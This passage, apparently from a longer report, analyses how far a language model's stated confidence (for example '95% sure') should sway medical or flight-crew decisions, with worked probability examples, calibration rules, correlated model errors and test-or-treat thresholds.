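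A model that recommends an action without giving a probability has still applied a threshold, and the user doesn't know where it is. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, examined this using written cases from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had recognised only 48% of emergencies. They asked GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, for probabilities, and it ranked the cases well. All the models they tested had AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99, although the 64 emergencies seem to be variants of just four written cases. When told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary hospital visit, GPT-5-mini sent about one and a half times as many of the true emergencies to hospital.

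This appears to conflict with *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, where models hardly abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose. Both tests included GPT-5-mini. Perhaps models switch more easily between two recommendations than from answering to abstaining. Developers can train models to abstain when their confidence is below a requested threshold, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the reward gives a model an incentive to do this without ensuring that it knows its true chance of being right.

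Most of the probabilities in Yamin and colleagues' test were poorly calibrated. A hospital can compensate by choosing the probability threshold that works best on cases its own experts have reviewed. It has few such cases for rare diseases, so the clinician still needs to know how often the model is right when it states 95%.

### What "95% sure" adds

One option is to believe the number. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, illustrates such complete deference with a listener who gives rain a 60% chance whenever a weather forecaster does. Elga argues that this is rarely reasonable, because the forecaster may be drunk or may not know that the listener has been seeding the clouds, and some forecasts are too absurd to believe however confident she is. If a crew has information the model lacks, they can give it to the model. More information doesn't fix poor judgement, and then the number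 is better treated as a reading from an instrument of uncertain quality. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) discusses treating people's beliefs in this way.

To interpret a stated confidence of 95%, the user has to know how much more often the model states it when it is right than when it is wrong. In an invented example, a model is right on 400 of 1,000 rare cases. It says "95% sure" for 380 of its 400 right answers (95%) and 480 of its 600 wrong ones (80%). Of those 860 answers, 44% are right, so seeing "95% sure" raises the probability that an answer is right only from 40% to 44%.

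The ratio 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, is the *likelihood ratio*. It multiplies the odds, like the factor of four in the section on medical cases, so 400:600 becomes 475:600, or 44%. The result would be the same if the model wrote "certain" or "70%" in exactly the same cases. To raise 40% to the 90% threshold, the model would have to say "95% sure" 13.5 times as often when right as when wrong.

Nobody has measured this ratio for double failures. It may be close to 1, because models tend to give the same few high numbers whatever the question. Kumaran also found that stated confidence tracks a model's readiness to commit to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. But some models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, even on ultra-rare diseases.

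The clinician also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the 40% already reflects the unusual blood result, and the model is confident because of that result, its confidence adds less evidence than the ratio implies.

A reading is useful only if it could change the decision by moving the probability across the action threshold. The table shows how high the probability must already be for "95% sure" to do that.

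| Likelihood ratio | Needed for a 50% threshold | Needed for a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 46% | 88% |
| 4 | 20% | 69% |
| 19 | 5% | 32% |

With a ratio of 1.19, the number changes the decision only for someone who had almost reached the threshold without it.

### When the reasoning behind the number may be unsound

A user who can't estimate the ratio can ask instead how likely it is that the number means anything. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this approach for scientific reports on catastrophes. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion really gives the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

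P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. That chance of a flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite studies of hospital drug charts that imply dosing errors in 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. They also describe a particle collider whose safety argument had a significant gap that physicists noticed only after the machine had run for five years.

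The same formula applies to high probabilities, where possible flaws lower the estimate. Ord and colleagues, who have in mind arguments that are very probably sound, note that the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities. A language model's confidence on an unfamiliar problem is much more likely to be worthless, so the correction matters even at 95%.

Suppose the crew thinks there is a 60% chance that the model's number is informative, in which case the answer is 95% likely to be right. Otherwise the crew falls back on a base rate of 40%. The result is

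0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.73.

This is well below a 90% threshold. Even a stated 100% would raise it only to 76%. The crew would have to be 91% sure that the number is informative to reach 90% with a stated 95%.

The calculation assumes that the 60% stays the same after the crew has seen the number. It shouldn't, if a worthless number is more likely to be high. Among cases where 40% of the answers are right, a calibrated model can say "95% sure" at most 42% of the time, or it would be claiming more right answers than there are. Suppose it does so 30% of the time, while a model whose numbers mean nothing does so 90% of the time. Seeing "95% sure" then lowers the chance that the number is informative from 60% to

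(0.6 × 0.3)/(0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 1/3,

and the chance that the answer is right from 73% to 58%.

The 40% may also be too high, because misunderstanding the emergency could make both the number meaningless and the answer wrong. If the model were right only 10% of the time when its number is uninformative, the 58% would fall to 38%. Ord and colleagues describe a similar dependence in Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactive heat, and this gap in the theory made the model built on it wrong too. The 73% is therefore closer to a best case than a neutral estimate.

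### Ignoring the number

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that if nothing is known about a forecast's calibration, the policy with the best worst-case result ignores the forecast. Acting on the forecast as stated is the best worst-case policy if the forecasts are right on average within each group of cases that lead to the same action, even if they aren't fully calibrated. A 90% threshold creates only two groups, the answers above it and those below, so this condition is much easier to check than calibration at every level of confidence.

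*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) covers the case where the user knows only a limit on the calibration error. It looks for the threshold that minimises the worst possible loss compared with the best threshold in hindsight. An action threshold of 90% stays the same while the ECE is at most 10 points. Above that, the confidence required is nine times the ECE, so it reaches 99% at 11 points and soon passes 100%, which means never acting on the number. If the limit applies to the error at every confidence level instead of the average, the required confidence passes 100% at 20 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECE of 6 points on medical exam questions and 34 on ultrasound cases. By this rule, a clinician could keep the 90% threshold for the exam questions and should ignore the stated confidence for the ultrasound cases.

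Rothblum and Yona tested their rule on a conventional statistical model that predicted deaths after brain injury. The model was less well calibrated for patients who had been short of oxygen, and at some thresholds using it was worse than not using it. The cautious rule, with an assumed ECE of 20 points, almost eliminated this harm. But when the model had plenty of training data, the same caution made decisions worse.

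*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* provides the best case for ignoring a language model's stated confidence. The study tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and scored one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and a loss of at least ten points for a wrong answer. The researchers overrode the models' own decisions and accepted only answers whose stated confidence passed the action threshold. All ten models scored higher this way, but still below the zero they would have scored by never answering.

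A clinician who ignored DeepSeek-V4's confidence would also lose useful information, because its most confident diagnoses of ultra-rare diseases were right far more often than the rest. Ignoring the number can still lead to treatment, since the cautious choice is to treat everyone if a disease is deadly and its treatment harmless.

### A warning in one direction

Low confidence can be more informative than high confidence. In the invented example, the model states less than 95% for 20 of its 400 right answers and 120 of its 600 wrong ones. Only 14% of these low-confidence answers are right, compared with 40% of all answers and 44% of those stated at 95% or more. A clinician could therefore disregard high numbers and treat low ones as a reason to order another test or call a colleague.

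This policy has two drawbacks. The first is false alarms. They are a minor problem in the rare cases, where 120 of the 140 warnings are justified. But if the model behaves the same way on 1,000 common cases and gets 950 right, it gives about 58 warnings, 48 of them false. Staff who mostly see common cases may learn to ignore the warnings before a rare case arrives.

The second harm comes from people trusting an answer because it carries no warning. In the rare cases, the model gives no warning for 480 of its 600 wrong answers. A clinician who used to check every answer and now checks only those with warnings would miss far more errors. The warnings help only if clinicians still make their usual checks when no warning appears.

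ChatGPT Health's advice has the same problem as stated confidence. Emergencies made up 11% of the main set of cases, and the service also told about 10% of the patients without one to go to hospital. Among the patients it didn't send, about 7% had an emergency. Someone who considers a missed emergency 20 times as bad as an unnecessary visit should go to hospital whenever the chance of an emergency is above a threshold of just under 5%, so they should go even if the service doesn't tell them to.

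### Ranking the options

A clinician who has five possible diagnoses and can test for only one today needs to know which to test first. It doesn't matter if the model's confidence in all five is too high, as long as the order is right. Ranking options like this is the best use for stated confidence, because the ranking can still be useful when calibration is poor, as it was for some models on ultra-rare diseases.

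But those results compare answers about different patients, so they don't show that the model correctly orders five diagnoses for the same patient. An estimator that responds only to the difficulty of the case would give all five the same confidence. Ranking also can't make up for a model that is right too rarely, and the right diagnosis may not be among the five. The clinician should also consider the stakes, and test first for a treatable disease that kills within hours even if the model ranks it third.

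### No time and no other help

Sometimes only a rough number is available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, because when a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to rely on.

The case for acting on the number is strongest when both mistakes are equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%. Suppose the crew must follow one of two checklists within a minute and considers them equally likely to be right. If the model states 95% confidence in the first checklist, even a likelihood ratio of 1.19 raises that checklist's probability of being right to 54%, so following it gives the crew a small gain on average.

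If wrongly following the first checklist would be nine times as harmful as wrongly following the second, the threshold is 90%. Both 54% and 73% fall below that, so the crew should follow the second. A stated 95% seems to justify following the first, so trusting it without checking would be most dangerous when one mistake is much worse than the other.

### A second model, a test or a specialist

Asking a second model takes only seconds, but agreement between models can be misleading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on a large collection of benchmark questions, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models from the same company matched only about two percentage points more often, so choosing another company's model doesn't help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question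 chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of model built for grading.

The effect on the crew's probability can be large. Suppose the first model is right 40% of the time. The second agrees with 70% of the first model's right answers and is wrong on 80% of the cases the first gets wrong. The last two columns show how likely the first model is to be right once the second has answered.

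| How often two wrong answers match | If the models agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 18% |
| 60% | 49% | 28% |
| 87% | 40% | 40% |

At a match rate of 87%, agreement provides no useful information. The match rates come from multiple-choice questions, where even independent errors often coincide, so they may be lower for free-form advice.

Asking the same model again has similar limits. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 replies per question from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 models. The largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of its replies on 77% of graduate-level science questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions.

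A medical test with a known error rate is usually much better evidence than a language model's unchecked confidence. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds two thresholds to Pauker and Kassirer's earlier work. The clinician should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test first if it is in between.

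Suppose a test is right for 95% of patients with the disease and 95% of those without it, and that doing the test is a twentieth as bad as missing the disease. If a wrong treatment is still nine times as bad as a missed disease, the clinician should test whenever the probability of disease is between 36% and 99%. That range includes the 44%, 58% and 73% calculated above and the stated 95%, so the clinician can order the test without deciding which of them is right.

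The next table compares policies on the 1,000 invented rare cases, counting each missed disease as one unit of harm. A disease counts as missed when the model's diagnosis is right but the clinician doesn't treat it.

| Policy | Wrong treatments | Missed diseases | Total cost, including tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat on the model's diagnosis | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Treat whenever the model says "95% sure" | 480 | 20 | 4,340 |
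| Test every patient for the model's diagnosis | 30 | 20 | 340 |
| Test only when the model says "95% sure" | 24 | 39 | 298 |

Acting directly on the model's stated confidence is by far the worst policy. The number is useful in the last row, where low confidence identifies patients for whom this test isn't worthwhile. But that saving depends on rates that someone would have to measure. If low confidence were no more common for wrong answers than for right ones, skipping those tests would raise the cost.

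When no such test exists, the clinician can call a specialist. With a 44% chance of the disease and a 90% threshold for treatment, the best choice without further information is not to treat, which leads to an average of 0.44 missed diseases per patient. An infallible specialist would prevent these misses, so the call would be worthwhile if the delay did less harm than they would. Real specialists make mistakes and may have read the same misleading case reports as the model, but they can examine the patient and ask questions.

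The clinician can also ask the model whether the known facts settle the decision, which is more useful than asking how sure it is. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) recommends this check, and recommends asking only for missing facts that could change the decision. On the HEART score for chest pain, 0 to 3 points means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate risk. If a patient has 4 points and the one missing result can add at most two, the risk is moderate whatever the result. A patient with 3 points could be at low or moderate risk, and a model that treats the missing result as normal would wrongly report low risk. Language models often make this mistake, so a clinician should check the list of missing facts against the record.

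The crew can likewise ask which instrument reading would make the model recommend the other checklist, then check that instrument. It can start with steps that both checklists share, or with one it can undo, and watch whether the aircraft responds as the model predicted. If it doesn't, the crew has good reason to stop following the model, however high its stated confidence. If the radio works, engineers on the ground may be able to help with the rest, although a crew on its way to Mars would wait many minutes for a reply.
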